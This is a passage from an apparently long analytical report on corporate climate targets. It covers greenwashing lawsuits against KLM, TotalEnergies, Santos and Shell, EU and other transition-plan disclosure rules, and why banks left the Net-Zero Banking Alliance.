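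Whether a target was misleading when announced is a separate question from whether it is enough or whether the company keeps it. If the boiler maker announced its 20% cut in 2021 without getting a price for a furnace or a wind contract, the announcement would have been misleading, even if a recession then halved its output and it met the target easily. If it had quotes, a budget and a board paper but missed the target because the grid connection came late, it would have broken its promise without misleading anyone. In either case, the small size of the cut would matter only if the company had made larger claims for it, for example that it matched the Paris Agreement.

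Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which member states implement through national laws, judges consider the impression the whole advert leaves on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and careful. They ask whether that impression is accurate and whether it could affect a decision to buy. The trader must be able to prove its claims. An advert can fail this test even if every sentence in it is true, because judges also consider pictures and omissions.

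### KLM and the sustainable future

Fossielvrij, a Dutch group that urges institutions to cut ties with fossil fuel companies, sued KLM in July 2022 over 19 adverts. Thirteen came from the airline's "Fly Responsibly" campaign. The other six promoted a fare sale or CO2ZERO, an optional payment towards tree planting or alternative fuel. The District Court of Amsterdam's *Judgment of 20 March 2024* (2024) found 15 of the 19 adverts misleading.

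Some of KLM's claims were vague. A billboard at Schiphol Airport showed a child on a swing in front of water and mountains and invited passengers to join KLM in creating a more sustainable future. The judges objected that the billboard did not make clear what the environmental benefit was or how flying with KLM would bring it about, and that the picture strengthened the impression of a benefit.

Other adverts were more specific and exaggerated what KLM was doing. The airline told readers that sustainable aviation fuel, which is made from waste and other non-fossil sources, would contribute by far the most to its path to net zero in 2050. At the time, this fuel made up less than 1% of the fuel KLM burned. KLM also advertised the first passenger flight on synthetic kerosene as a major step towards a sustainable future, but said at the hearing that no second flight had followed and none was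 planned.

KLM had also listed carbon offsetting among the measures that would reduce its emissions. The judges held that this was factually wrong, since planting trees does not reduce an aircraft's emissions. They also rejected the name CO2ZERO because it suggested that passengers could cancel out their flight's emissions.

Four adverts passed. One showed the group's emissions from 2005 to 2020 beside its ambition for 2030, and Fossielvrij had not shown that anything in it was wrong. Two others made no real claim about KLM, and the last was aimed at business customers, whom the law does not protect. The judges accepted that KLM may advertise flights and talk about its climate ambitions without warning passengers that flying is unsustainable, but it must be honest and concrete.

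Fossielvrij had asked the court for a ban, an order to publish corrections and a penalty of €100,000 for each breach. The court declared the 15 adverts unlawful and awarded Fossielvrij about €18,200 in costs. KLM had already stopped using the adverts, and the judges saw no sign that it would start again.

### TotalEnergies and its own scenario

In 2021 the French oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies and promoted its ambition to reach carbon neutrality by 2050. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued the company in March 2022. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Décision du 23 Octobre 2025* (2025), they also objected to its claims about the environmental merits of fossil gas and biofuels.

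The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris held that TotalEnergies was likely to mislead consumers about the extent of its environmental commitments by stating its ambitions to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and to be a major player in the energy transition. Bloomberg Law's *TotalEnergies Gets Court Rebuke for Misleading Net Zero Vow* (2025) reports that the judges found consumers would think the company was following the science behind the Paris Agreement, which called for an immediate cut in fossil fuel output. The company had not told them that it was using its own scenario, or that it was still increasing its oil and gas production.

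The Paris Judicial Court's ruling against TotalEnergies was the first to find a big oil and gas producer liable for making its climate plans look greener than they were, according to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025). But the claimants' win was narrow. Jones Day, one of whose lawyers represented the company, reports in *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025) that the court found three of 44 communications misleading and ordered the removal of one statement from a subsidiary's website. Linklaters, a law firm with no stated role in the case, also reports in *France* that most of the claims failed.

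The judges said it was not their role to evaluate the credibility of the company's scenarios, according to *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies*, a longer version of Jones Day's note published on Mondaq. They faulted TotalEnergies for what it had left out. A company with an equally weak scenario could presumably have avoided the finding by explaining, beside the word "neutrality", that the scenario was its own and that its oil and gas output would keep growing. The ruling has some force because few marketing departments would want to print that, but it doesn't press companies to improve their scenarios.

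### Santos and its roadmap

In December 2020 Santos, one of Australia's largest gas producers, told investors that it would cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26% to 30% by 2030 and reach net zero in those scopes by 2040. The company called the plan clear and credible, and its chief executive, Kevin Gallagher, called it "realistic, doable". The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a campaign group that holds shares in Santos, sued in August 2021. It sought an injunction and declarations that Santos had broken the law, but no damages.

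The Federal Court of Australia (2026) dismissed every claim in *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited* in February 2026. Justice Natalie Markovic's 854-paragraph judgment is unusually revealing about how a company sets a target, because Santos had to disclose internal files to show that it had reasonable grounds.

A good part of the argument was about the emissions baseline. Data that Santos's planning team compiled in May 2020 put 2030 output at about 104 million barrels of oil equivalent a year and emissions, after later adjustments, at 5.9 million tonnes. Gallagher wanted output to stay at 120 million barrels, and on 11 August he told staff to assume that figure from 2025 onwards, with emissions flat at 5.9 million tonnes. Ying Luo, the project lead who had to change the slide, wrote to a colleague that the flat emissions figures had "effectively no basis".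 ACCR argued that Santos had in effect assumed it could produce about 17 million barrels a year without any emissions.

Santos replied that it could choose which fields to develop. Its existing projects emitted about 52 to 55 kilograms per barrel on average, and its growth options 27 to 36. Markovic accepted this, and also accepted that the planning team's data recorded options for the chief executive to choose between. Luo testified that the change made sense to her as a decision from the top, although no analysis from below supported it.

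This was a generous reading of the evidence. Even from the cleaner fields, 17 million barrels would add roughly half a million tonnes a year, a rise of 8% to 10%, unless Santos also produced less from its dirtier fields. Santos might well have done so, but nobody had calculated the effect before the figure went to the board. Under Australian law, a company can have reasonable grounds for a statement even if it prepared the statement poorly.

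ACCR also complained that Santos kept using the word "reduction" even though the steps planned for the 2030s relied on carbon credits. Santos hoped to supply customers with hydrogen made from gas, bury the carbon dioxide from making it, and earn credits for the customers' lower emissions. If this failed, it could buy credits, which would have cost A$10 million to A$20 million for two million tonnes at 2020 prices. Markovic found that no reasonable investor would have understood net zero to mean no emissions at all, and that a 2021 report had mentioned "offset initiatives".

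Markovic and the Amsterdam judges reached different conclusions on this point. KLM lost partly because it presented offsets to airline passengers as reductions. Santos won a case about its statements to investors, who in her view knew that oil and gas companies adapt as technology and rules change. SBTi's standard and ISO's draft would not let either company count credits towards its reduction target.

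Markovic applied the same reasonable-investor test to the argument about the word "credible". She held that a reasonable investor would see that a 20-year roadmap depended on markets and laws beyond the company's control. She noted that the coloured bars on the slide became paler in the later years, which suggested imprecision. She wrote that a realistic plan is one that can be achieved, not one that necessarily will be.

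That is a sensible point about the word "realistic", but Gallagher had used the roadmap to set Santos apart from competitors who, he suggested, had no plan or only aspirations. Santos asked investors to believe its plan was firmer than its rivals', then defended it in court by pointing out how uncertain such plans are. Riona Moodley, an academic quoted in UNSW's *Santos case ruling is not green light for greenwashing* (2026), says the outcome depended on the evidence Santos was able to produce and does not permit companies to say whatever they like. Monash Lens' *Santos greenwashing case* is more critical of the ruling but predicts that the standard for such claims will rise over time.

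ACCR appealed on 17 March 2026. Its co-chief executive, Brynn O'Brien, argues in a statement (ACCR, 2026) that the judgment sets a standard well below what investors expect and leaves them to find the assumptions behind each claim. The appeal judges could change the test, or keep it but disagree with Markovic about what a reasonable investor would have understood.

### Shell and the percentage

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell under a general rule in the Dutch Civil Code that people and companies must act with the care society can expect of them, so it did not need to show that Shell had misled anyone. In May 2021 the district court in The Hague agreed that Shell was falling short. It ordered the company to cut its net emissions across all three scopes by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. For scope 3, Shell had to make a serious effort to reach the figure but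 did not have to guarantee it.

The Hague Court of Appeal overturned that order on 12 November 2024 but upheld Shell's duty to limit its emissions. Human rights treaties bind governments, but the judges also used them to work out what society can expect of companies. They held that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, and that companies like Shell have this duty because they have contributed heavily to the problem and have the means to help. Shell could not rely on obeying European climate laws alone to meet it.

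The judges then had to decide whether Shell's duty required a 45% cut. For scopes 1 and 2, Shell already had a target of halving its emissions between 2016 and 2030, which is slightly stricter than what Milieudefensie wanted, and it had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023. A Dutch court can order someone to obey the law only if a breach has happened or is imminent, and the judges saw no sign of either.

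Scope 3 was harder because the 45% figure came from global pathways, and the judges found that it could not simply be applied to one company. For example, if a supplier sells gas to a power station that used to burn coal, the supplier's scope 3 emissions rise while global emissions fall. Pathways for the oil and gas sector would have been a better guide, but they differed too much to yield one figure for Shell. The judges also rejected Milieudefensie's fallback requests for 35% or 25%.

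Their second reason was that an order might not do any good. Shell sells a great deal of fuel that other companies produce, and it could meet a scope 3 target by giving up some of that trade, which competitors would take over. The boiler maker could do the same. If a third of its 5 million tonnes of scope 3 emissions came from boilers that it bought from another factory and resold, it could drop that business and report a cut of 1.7 million tonnes, while another dealer supplied the same boilers to the same houses.

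The argument about trade is convincing, but the one about percentages is less so. Any split of the carbon budget among companies involves a judgement about fairness, so a court that waits for scientists to agree on one may never set a figure. Judges often put figures on uncertain things, as when they award damages for pain. But a judge who picked 25% for Shell would be setting energy policy for one company while its competitors faced no such order, and the Hague judges had reason to leave that to legislators.

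Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025. That court does not hear evidence again, so the group had to argue that the appeal judges had applied the law wrongly or given inadequate reasons. In May 2025 Milieudefensie announced a second case against Shell, over new oil and gas fields. The appeal judges had remarked that investment in new fields might conflict with Shell's duty, and an order about fields would not need to set a percentage for emissions cuts.

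### What European law now asks of a future claim

Since 27 September 2026, companies that advertise to consumers in the EU have had to meet a more precise test. Directive 2024/825 adds several rules on environmental claims to the law under which KLM and TotalEnergies lost. One of them concerns claims about future environmental performance, such as "climate neutral by 2040". A claim of this kind is misleading, if it could affect a consumer's decision, unless the company has all of the following:

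- clear, objective and verifiable commitments that anyone can read;
- a detailed and realistic implementation plan, with measurable targets, dates and the resources set aside for them;
- an independent expert who checks the plan regularly and whose findings consumers can see.

If the boiler maker advertised "climate neutral by 2045" on its vans, it would have to publish a plan showing, say, an electric furnace in 2029 and the money for it. It would also have to pay an independent expert to check regularly whether the furnace was in place. Under the older law, Fossielvrij had to persuade judges, advert by advert, that KLM had been too vague. Now a campaigner or consumer authority can begin by asking for the plan and the expert's report, and a company that has neither is breaking the law.

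The rule covers adherence well but hardly addresses adequacy, because a plan only has to be achievable to count as "realistic". The boiler maker's old promise of 20% by 2030 would probably pass if it came with a furnace order and a competent expert. The directive does not require a target to match any temperature limit or emissions pathway. It also does not define "regularly", so both annual and five-yearly checks may be defensible until a court decides.

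Another new rule bans any claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate because the company has bought offsets, even if no one shows that consumers were misled. KLM probably could not sell the tree-planting half of CO2ZERO under that name today. A company may still tell people that it pays for forest projects, as long as it doesn't say that this makes the product cleaner.

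The directive covers what companies tell consumers. It would not apply to the slides Santos showed investors even if Santos were European, because investor communications come under other laws, including those on transition plans.

The European Commission's Green Claims Directive, proposed in March 2023, would have gone further by requiring companies to support their environmental claims with scientific evidence and have an accredited verifier approve them before publication. In June 2025, shortly before the planned final round of negotiations, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, objecting that it would burden some 30 million very small businesses. The final meeting was cancelled and the talks stalled. So an ordinary claim about a product's present performance, such as "made with 30% less carbon", does not need a verifier's approval in advance, while a claim about a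 2045 target needs an independent expert to check it for as long as the company makes it.

### Whether validation has helped a defendant

KLM was the only one of the four companies with targets validated by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). It had promised to cut its emissions by 12% in total, and by 30% per passenger-kilometre, between 2019 and 2030. One of the 19 adverts mentioned that KLM was developing its own path based on SBTi. The judges did not consider this decisive, because KLM had not based any specific claim on the validation, and they still found the advert misleading.

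That is weak evidence that validation is useless in court. KLM lost over its swing imagery and its claims about synthetic kerosene, which nobody had validated. If it had advertised only the 12% cut, with the base year and a link to the validation, Fossielvrij would have had much less to attack. But a company is unlikely to pay to advertise a 12% cut, so the adverts that need defending tend to make claims that validation does not cover.

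The other three companies produce oil and gas, for which SBTi has no method. Santos won without an outside check on its targets, even though Professor Collis, a corporate strategy expert whose evidence both sides relied on, said that long-term planning calls for "externally validated" analysis. Santos's internal records helped its case. Markovic traced the work on the targets back to 2016 through strategy papers, climate reports and the creation of a team to cut emissions. For this reason, Turnbull, Button and colleagues (2026) advise companies in *ACCR v Santos* to keep good records. They are lawyers at Allens, an Australian firm that advises companies on climate reporting.

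Validation alone will not satisfy the new EU rule either. SBTi's validators don't judge whether a transition plan is feasible, and they check progress only every five years. A validated company that wants to advertise its 2045 goal to European consumers still needs an expert to judge whether the plan is realistic and to publish the findings.

### Companies that stop talking

A company can avoid these legal risks by saying nothing about its climate targets, which campaigners call greenhushing. There is some evidence that legal risk contributes to it. KLM maintained that its adverts were lawful but stopped running them as a precaution. South Pole, which sells carbon credits and climate advice, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022, and almost a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based targets beyond the bare minimum. The survey records only stated intentions, and South Pole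 wants companies to talk more about their targets, but SBTi also dropped its own draft rule on announcing net-zero ambitions after lawyers warned of greenwashing claims.

In June 2024 Canada's parliament amended the Competition Act to make companies support claims about the climate benefits of their business with evidence that followed an internationally recognised method. Within days the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, removed almost everything from its website. In 2025 the Royal Bank of Canada dropped its C$500 billion sustainable finance target, citing the new law as one reason. That November the government proposed to repeal parts of the amendment, saying it had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental work.

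The Amsterdam court refused Fossielvrij's request for a ban on any advert similar to the ones it had challenged, partly because KLM could not have known in advance what counted as similar and might have said less than it needed to. The court thought so broad a ban would breach the right to free expression. In its case against Santos, by contrast, ACCR argued that a ruling in its favour would not discourage companies that prepared their plans diligently and announced them honestly.

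Both can be right, because companies fall silent about different things. Passengers lost no information when KLM took down its billboard, since the 12% and 30% targets were still in its published climate plan. The Royal Bank's customers did lose information, because outsiders need a dated figure to check whether a company keeps its word. A law that punishes vague claims but leaves a clear way to make precise ones should produce more silence like KLM's. Directive 2024/825 is fairly well designed for this, although the cost of an independent expert may persuade a small company not to publish its target.

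Companies also go quiet about their climate targets for other reasons. About 320 targets disappeared around 2020, before any of these four rulings, when missed targets rarely drew press coverage and even more rarely led to lawsuits. American companies have had political reasons to talk less about the climate, separate from any legal risk. Even so, most S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025.

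The penalties so far would not deter a large company. KLM paid about €18,200 in costs, TotalEnergies had to take down one statement, and Santos was awarded its costs. Turnbull and colleagues leave open whether the costs order against ACCR will discourage other groups from bringing similar cases in Australia. Companies do seem to be deterred by the prospect of years of hearings and of staff being questioned in court about their emails, and KLM withdrew its adverts without a court order. On this evidence, the suits have probably reduced misleading advertising somewhat, with a modest loss of information. They have done little to make targets stronger, and a company that has never announced a target can't be sued for a misleading one. Only a legal duty to publish a plan would stop companies from staying silent.

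## Laws that require climate transition plans

Several governments have passed laws about climate transition plans, but most of these laws still let a company have no plan as long as it admits this. A law can ask a company for five different things:

- to disclose its plan, if it has one;
- to explain why it has none;
- to adopt a plan;
- to carry the plan out;
- to make the plan adequate, for example by matching it to a 1.5°C pathway.

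If a law only required disclosure, the boiler maker could avoid it by not writing a plan. If the law also required the company to explain why it had no plan, it could cite uncertain heat pump subsidies in a single sentence. If it had to adopt a plan, the board could approve the old 20% target along with the furnace order. A duty to carry out the plan would let a regulator act if the company had not installed the new furnace by the end of 2029. Only a requirement that the plan be adequate would let anyone object to the 20% target itself.

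| Law or standard | Disclose a plan | Explain its absence | Adopt one | Carry it out | Make it adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting standard ESRS E1-1 | Yes | Must state whether and when it will adopt one | No | No | No, but must explain how its targets fit 1.5°C |
| EU due diligence directive, 2024 text | Through the reporting rules | No | Yes | Yes | Had to aim at 1.5°C through "best efforts" |
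| EU due diligence directive, since 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
| International standard IFRS S2 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| UK listing rules, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Swiss law | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly: every company must reach net zero by 2050 |

### What EU companies have to report

Under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, large companies publish sustainability information in their annual management reports. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) set the contents, and requirement E1-1 covers the transition plan. In the version that companies used for their first reports, a company with a plan has to explain:

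- how its emissions targets are compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C;
- the main ways it will cut emissions and the actions it has planned;
- how much it will invest to carry out the plan;
- the emissions that its existing factories and products will lock in for years to come;
- any significant spending on coal, oil and gas;
- how the plan fits its business strategy, and whether the board has approved it;
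- its progress so far.

The item on locked-in emissions would be awkward for the boiler maker, which adds 5 million tonnes of future emissions every year. But a company without a plan only has to state whether it will adopt one and, if so, when, so it can comply by saying it won't. The Chancery Lane Project, a group of lawyers who write climate clauses for contracts, says a company must disclose its plan "or explain otherwise". The standard also doesn't require a company to change targets that aren't compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

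In 2025 EU lawmakers delayed the reporting duty for most companies by two years. In February 2026 they narrowed it with *Directive (EU) 2026/470*, which lawyers call Omnibus I. The new directive also amended the 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires very large companies to look for and deal with human rights and environmental harm in their own operations and supply chains.

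| Who must comply | Before Omnibus I | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting: EU companies | Those above two of three limits (250 staff, €50 million turnover, €25 million in assets), plus smaller listed companies | More than 1,000 staff and more than €450 million turnover |
| Reporting: non-EU groups | More than €150 million turnover in the EU | More than €450 million turnover in the EU |
| Due diligence: EU companies | More than 1,000 staff and more than €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 staff and more than €1.5 billion turnover |
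| Due diligence: non-EU companies | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |

Suppose the boiler maker is an EU company with 1,200 staff and sales of €600 million. It still has to report, but the due diligence directive no longer covers it. A competitor with 600 staff and sales of €150 million would have had to report under the old thresholds but now has no duty under either law.

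Companies above the thresholds may also leave more out. In exceptional cases, they can omit information if disclosing it would seriously harm their commercial position. They must disclose that they have done so, and readers must still get a fair and balanced picture of the business. The boiler maker might use this exemption to withhold the year it plans to stop making gas boilers, which is probably the most useful date in the plan.

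Omnibus I did not amend the reporting directive's list of required topics, so companies still have to describe their plans for a business model compatible with 1.5°C. But according to DLA Piper's *Horizon* (2026), the EU published a shorter set of detailed standards in September 2026, which companies should start using for financial years from January 2027. Member states have until March 2027 to write the new thresholds into national law, and Legal 500's *ESG Insights* (2026) reports that most were still drafting in November 2026.

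### The duty that the EU passed and then repealed

Before Omnibus I, Article 22 of the due diligence directive would have required companies to adopt a climate transition plan, carry it out, and update it every year. The plan had to aim, through best efforts, to make the company's business compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C and with the EU's climate targets. It needed targets for 2030 and every five years up to 2050, a list of actions, and figures for the funding behind those actions.

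The Commission first proposed only a duty to adopt a climate transition plan, and the Parliament and the Council added the duty to carry it out, according to NOVA BHRE's *The EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, a university commentary. BSR, a network of companies that work on sustainability, welcomed the change in *CSDDD*, noting that earlier climate rules for business had focused on disclosure.

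Article 22 was weaker than it looked. A company that reported a plan under the reporting directive counted as having adopted one. National supervisors had to check that companies adopted a plan and that its design met the requirements, but the due diligence directive was much less clear about who would check whether companies carried out their plans. Its rules on compensation did not cover the plans.

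In 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the words "put into effect". A group of legal academics objected, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU legal academics express concern about the weakening of Article 22 CSDDD*. They argued that states have a legal obligation to regulate companies' emissions, and that companies would run a greater legal risk if they published plans without acting on them. They also expected differing national rules, more litigation, and a more disorderly and costly transition. ClientEarth's *The Omnibus I Negotiations in light of the ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2025) also argued that any dilution would put the EU in breach of its obligations, as the International Court of Justice had described them that July, though the court's opinion is not binding. Lawmakers deleted the duty before any company had to comply with it. The Commission and the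 Council had both wanted only to simplify it, according to the law firm Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*.

The lawmakers gave three reasons: the duty was disproportionate, it placed an administrative burden on companies and supervisors, and it could lead to legal uncertainty. The third is the most convincing, because nobody could have been sure what "best efforts" towards 1.5°C required of a cement company in a decade when the world is expected to pass 1.5°C. The argument about administration is weaker. The largest EU companies have to describe their plans under the reporting directive anyway, so their main extra burden would have been carrying them out.

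### IFRS S2 and two countries with binding rules

Outside the EU, most new rules start from IFRS S2, a climate disclosure standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued in June 2023. It has legal effect only where a country adopts it (Mondaq, *Corporate Reporting*). By October 2026, 37 jurisdictions were using the board's standards or taking steps to adopt them, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Corporate Reporting Consultation Signals Future Sustainability Reporting Direction* (2026).

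IFRS S2 requires a company to disclose any transition plan it has, including the plan's main assumptions and dependencies. A company with no plan doesn't have to explain why. The standard is written for investors, so a company reports what could affect its own prospects, such as its cash flow or cost of borrowing. The company must also state whether a third party has validated its targets. Investors can use this to decide whether to look for an SBTi validation, but not to judge whether the target needs to be stronger.

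Australia has required its largest companies to report under a version of IFRS S2 since January 2025. Auditors must check the reports, lightly at first and later to the standard of reasonable assurance. For financial years that begin before 2028, only the regulator or a prosecutor can take a company to court over statements about its transition plan in its sustainability report. A campaign group like the one that sued Santos would have to wait for later reports or sue over something the company told investors elsewhere.

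Switzerland's Climate and Innovation Act, in force since 2025, is unusual in requiring all companies to reach net zero in scopes 1 and 2 by 2050. They may write a roadmap for getting there, and those that do can apply for subsidies. A separate ordinance requires listed companies, banks and insurers with at least 500 staff to report on climate, including a transition plan comparable with Switzerland's climate goals, or to explain why they have not. Directors can be fined up to 100,000 francs for false statements in the report. The Act sets no fine for a company that misses the 2050 target. An outsider trying to enforce the target in 2035 could measure a company only against its own roadmap, if it had written one.

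### The UK's promise and its present rules

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to make financial institutions and the 100 largest companies on the London stock market develop and implement credible plans aligned with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Companies would have had to adopt a plan, carry it out and ensure it was adequate. In June 2025 the government consulted on how to do this. According to PwC, the options included a duty to develop and disclose a plan, perhaps with a separate document every three years, and a duty to deliver on it. The consultation also asked about companies' liability if they failed to deliver.

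The responses differed mostly over how far to go beyond IFRS S2. IRSG, which represents the City of London's financial industry, supported the ISSB's framework as the baseline. E3G, a climate think tank, called for the same rules for financial institutions, listed companies and large private ones in its *Transition plan consultation response* (2025). The government also aimed to cut the cost of regulation for business by 25%, and Linklaters noted that any decision on plans would have to fit with that goal.

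The government has not yet decided. Its wider consultation on company reporting, published in September 2026, left the manifesto commitment to later announcements (Slaughter and May, *Modernising Corporate Reporting*, 2026). Two months later, campaigners were still urging the prime minister to keep the promise (BusinessGreen, *'Now is the time to deliver'*, 2026).

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates listed companies, has introduced a much weaker duty. From January 2027 these companies must state whether they have published a transition plan and where readers can find it, or explain why they have none, but they do not have to write one, according to the National Law Review's *UK Replaces TCFD Climate Disclosure Rules with Broader Sustainability Reporting*. In January 2026 the FCA proposed making the rest of the climate disclosures compulsory, but in September it settled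 on "comply or explain". Under the FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026), a company that leaves something out must summarise what is missing, explain why and describe any steps it will take to fill the gap. The first reports should appear in 2028.

### Who checks the plan, and against what

In the EU, the auditor gives limited assurance that the sustainability report complies with the reporting standards. Omnibus I also dropped the idea of moving to reasonable assurance later. For the boiler maker, the auditor would probably compare the furnace budget in the plan with the one the board approved, and check that the plan covers every required topic. The auditor would not assess whether 20% was enough. In the UK, companies need no outside assurance, but they must disclose whether they obtained any and, if so, who gave it, what it covered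 and at what level.

Financial supervisors do review plans, but for the bank's safety. The International Bar Association's *Finance* describes rules from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority that require banks and insurers to account for climate risk in how they are run. EU banks must write plans for the financial risks of the transition, and supervisors assess those plans. A supervisor could be satisfied with a bank that lends to coal mines if the loans are short-term and well secured.

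Courts get involved when a plan misleads someone. Directive 2024/825 also applies if a company advertises the plan's goals to consumers. But lawmakers often shield companies from lawsuits over what they have to publish. In the UK, directors already have some protection from liability for statements in the main narrative part of the annual report, and Eversheds Sutherland notes that the government may extend that protection to sustainability information elsewhere.

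American judges have questioned whether governments can require some of these disclosures. On 9 November 2026 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked California's law on reporting climate-related financial risks, along with the scope 3 part of its emissions reporting law. Simpson Thacher (2026) reports that the judges let scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead as ordinary commercial speech, but found that the other requirements compelled speech that the Constitution protects more strongly. A law requiring a transition plan would probably face the same objection, since a plan is even less like a factual measurement than a risk report is.

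Outside these cases, nobody checks. SBTi's validators confirm only that a plan exists and has the required parts.

### What Shell's plan shows and leaves out

Shell's *Energy Transition Strategy 2024* won 78% of the votes at the company's annual meeting that May. Shell did not have to follow E1-1, but its plan contains much of what the standard requires. Besides the scope 1 and 2 target that the Hague judges considered, Shell promises to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 15% to 20% between 2016 and 2030. It also has an ambition to cut customers' emissions from its oil products by 15% to 20% between 2021 and 2030.

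Shell planned to invest $10 billion to $15 billion in low-carbon energy from 2023 to 2025, and $22 billion to $25 billion a year in total in 2024 and 2025. Low-carbon energy would therefore get roughly a seventh to a fifth of its spending. The company was not planning to shrink, since it expected its liquefied natural gas business to grow by 20% to 30% by 2030 and its oil production to stay about level.

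It is harder to tell what Shell's total emissions would be in 2030, because an intensity target does not limit them. If Shell sold 20% more energy at 15% lower intensity, its emissions would rise by 2%. Its ambition for oil products does not cover gas, the part of the business that was due to grow. Shell believes that its strategy supports the 1.5°C goal, and E1-1 would require it to explain why, but the pathways for oil and gas differ so much that a company can choose one that suits it.

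### Whether investors can judge plans for themselves

Governments that require disclosure without a test of adequacy expect investors to judge companies' plans. Investors can compare many companies, they have money at stake, and they don't need lawmakers to agree on how to divide the carbon budget. A regulator that tested adequacy would have to decide each company's share, even for companies whose products no emissions pathway covers. Disclosure can also change what companies do at little cost to them. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, studied a UK rule that made listed companies publish their emissions from 2013. These companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies, and their profit margins did not change significantly.

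That is good evidence for publishing tonnes, but a plan is much harder to compare than a number. Studies of published plans mostly find gaps where an investor would need detail:

- The 2% of companies that reported on all 21 of CDP's indicators, a figure cited in the UN group's 2024 review, were 140 out of nearly 6,000.
- The consultancy EY judged in 2023 that 5% of the 100 largest companies on the London market had published plans that would count as credible under draft UK guidance.
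- Colesanti Senni, Schimanski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to look for 64 indicators in the reports of the heavy emitters followed by Climate Action 100+. Companies disclosed more about their targets than about how they would meet them.

Each study has weaknesses. CDP relies on its own questionnaire, EY sells advice on transition plans, and the third study used a language model, which can miss or misread sentences. A company may also have a better plan than it publishes. But the three studies used different methods and samples, and all found that published plans lacked detail. They mostly cover voluntary disclosures, so compulsory reporting under the EU standard may be more detailed.

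The UK's experience with comply or explain is less encouraging. Minerva, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares, told the FCA that the old version of the rule had let gaps in disclosure become "structural rather than temporary". It also warned that investors cannot credibly assess transition plans when reporting is partial or absent (Cindrak, 2026, *FCA Sustainability Disclosure Proposals*). The FCA still kept comply or explain. Minerva sells analysis that depends on better data, but its complaint is consistent with the studies.

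Even with better data, investors would still ask whether a plan will make money. If the law allows gas boilers until 2040, a plan to sell them until then may be excellent for the boiler maker's shareholders, who could understand it fully and vote for it. Some investors care about the climate for its own sake, or own so many companies that climate damage caused by one reduces their returns from others. They can use a published plan to press for change, but a majority of shareholders may disagree with them.

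Lawmakers who don't want to set a percentage emissions cut for every company can still require each one to carry out its own plan. Supervisors would then check whether a company had, for example, replaced a furnace by the planned date, rather than judge whether its emissions were consistent with climate goals. But boards would write easier plans, so the law would also need to set some minimum.

The EU has kept a rule of this kind in its carbon market, where factories get some of their emission permits free. Under changes made in 2023, a plant whose emissions per tonne of product are in the highest fifth of its category must have a plan to reach climate neutrality by 2050, or lose a fifth of its free permits. The operator chooses the plan's milestones, and accredited verifiers check whether the plant has met them, first for the period up to the end of 2025 and then every five years. A plant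 that has missed them loses the same fifth of its free permits.

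## Companies that left climate alliances and validation schemes

Companies can leave voluntary climate schemes whenever they like, whereas factories can't opt out of the EU's carbon market. SBTi was worried about losing companies when it made Version 2.0 of its standard more flexible. The idea that stricter criteria drive members out fits the oil companies that quit SBTi's work on a standard for their industry. It fits the banks, insurers and asset managers that left climate alliances much less well, because most of them left under legal and political pressure in the United States, and several banks left after the rules had been loosened.

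### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) started in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Mark Carney, then a UN envoy on climate finance, helped launch it. Members promised to align their lending and investments with net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner. It once had more than 138 members with over 40% of the world's banking assets, according to MIT Sloan's *Banks’ climate pledges don’t add up to change, research finds*. Membership peaked at nearly 150, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

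In October 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded information from six US banks about their membership in the alliance, as Mondaq's *Large insurance companies leave Net Zero Insurance Alliance* recounts. The attorneys general raised concerns under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A bank may decide on its own to stop lending to coal mines, but if forty banks agreed to stop together, a mine could argue that they had organised a boycott. The alliance said it did not require members to refuse finance to anyone, and the big American banks stayed for another two years.

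In 2024 the alliance tightened its guidelines. From November 2025, banks' targets had to cover their business of helping companies sell bonds and shares.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo left two weeks later, Citigroup and Bank of America on 31 December, and Morgan Stanley on 2 January 2025, according to ClimaTalk's *Dropouts*. JPMorgan Chase and the largest Canadian banks had left by the end of January. None of the banks gave an official reason, Climate Home reported.

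The American banks may have left to avoid the rule on bonds and shares, which had not yet taken effect. They may also have been responding to political and legal pressure, since they left just after the election and within weeks of Republican attorneys general suing large asset managers, including BlackRock and State Street, in a case that cited membership of similar groups.

What happened next helps to separate the two. On 15 April 2025 the alliance announced that its members had voted "overwhelmingly" for looser rules:

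| | 2024 guidelines | April 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Banks "shall" set targets, or explain why not | Recommended |
| Temperature goal | 1.5°C | Well below 2°C, "striving for" 1.5°C |
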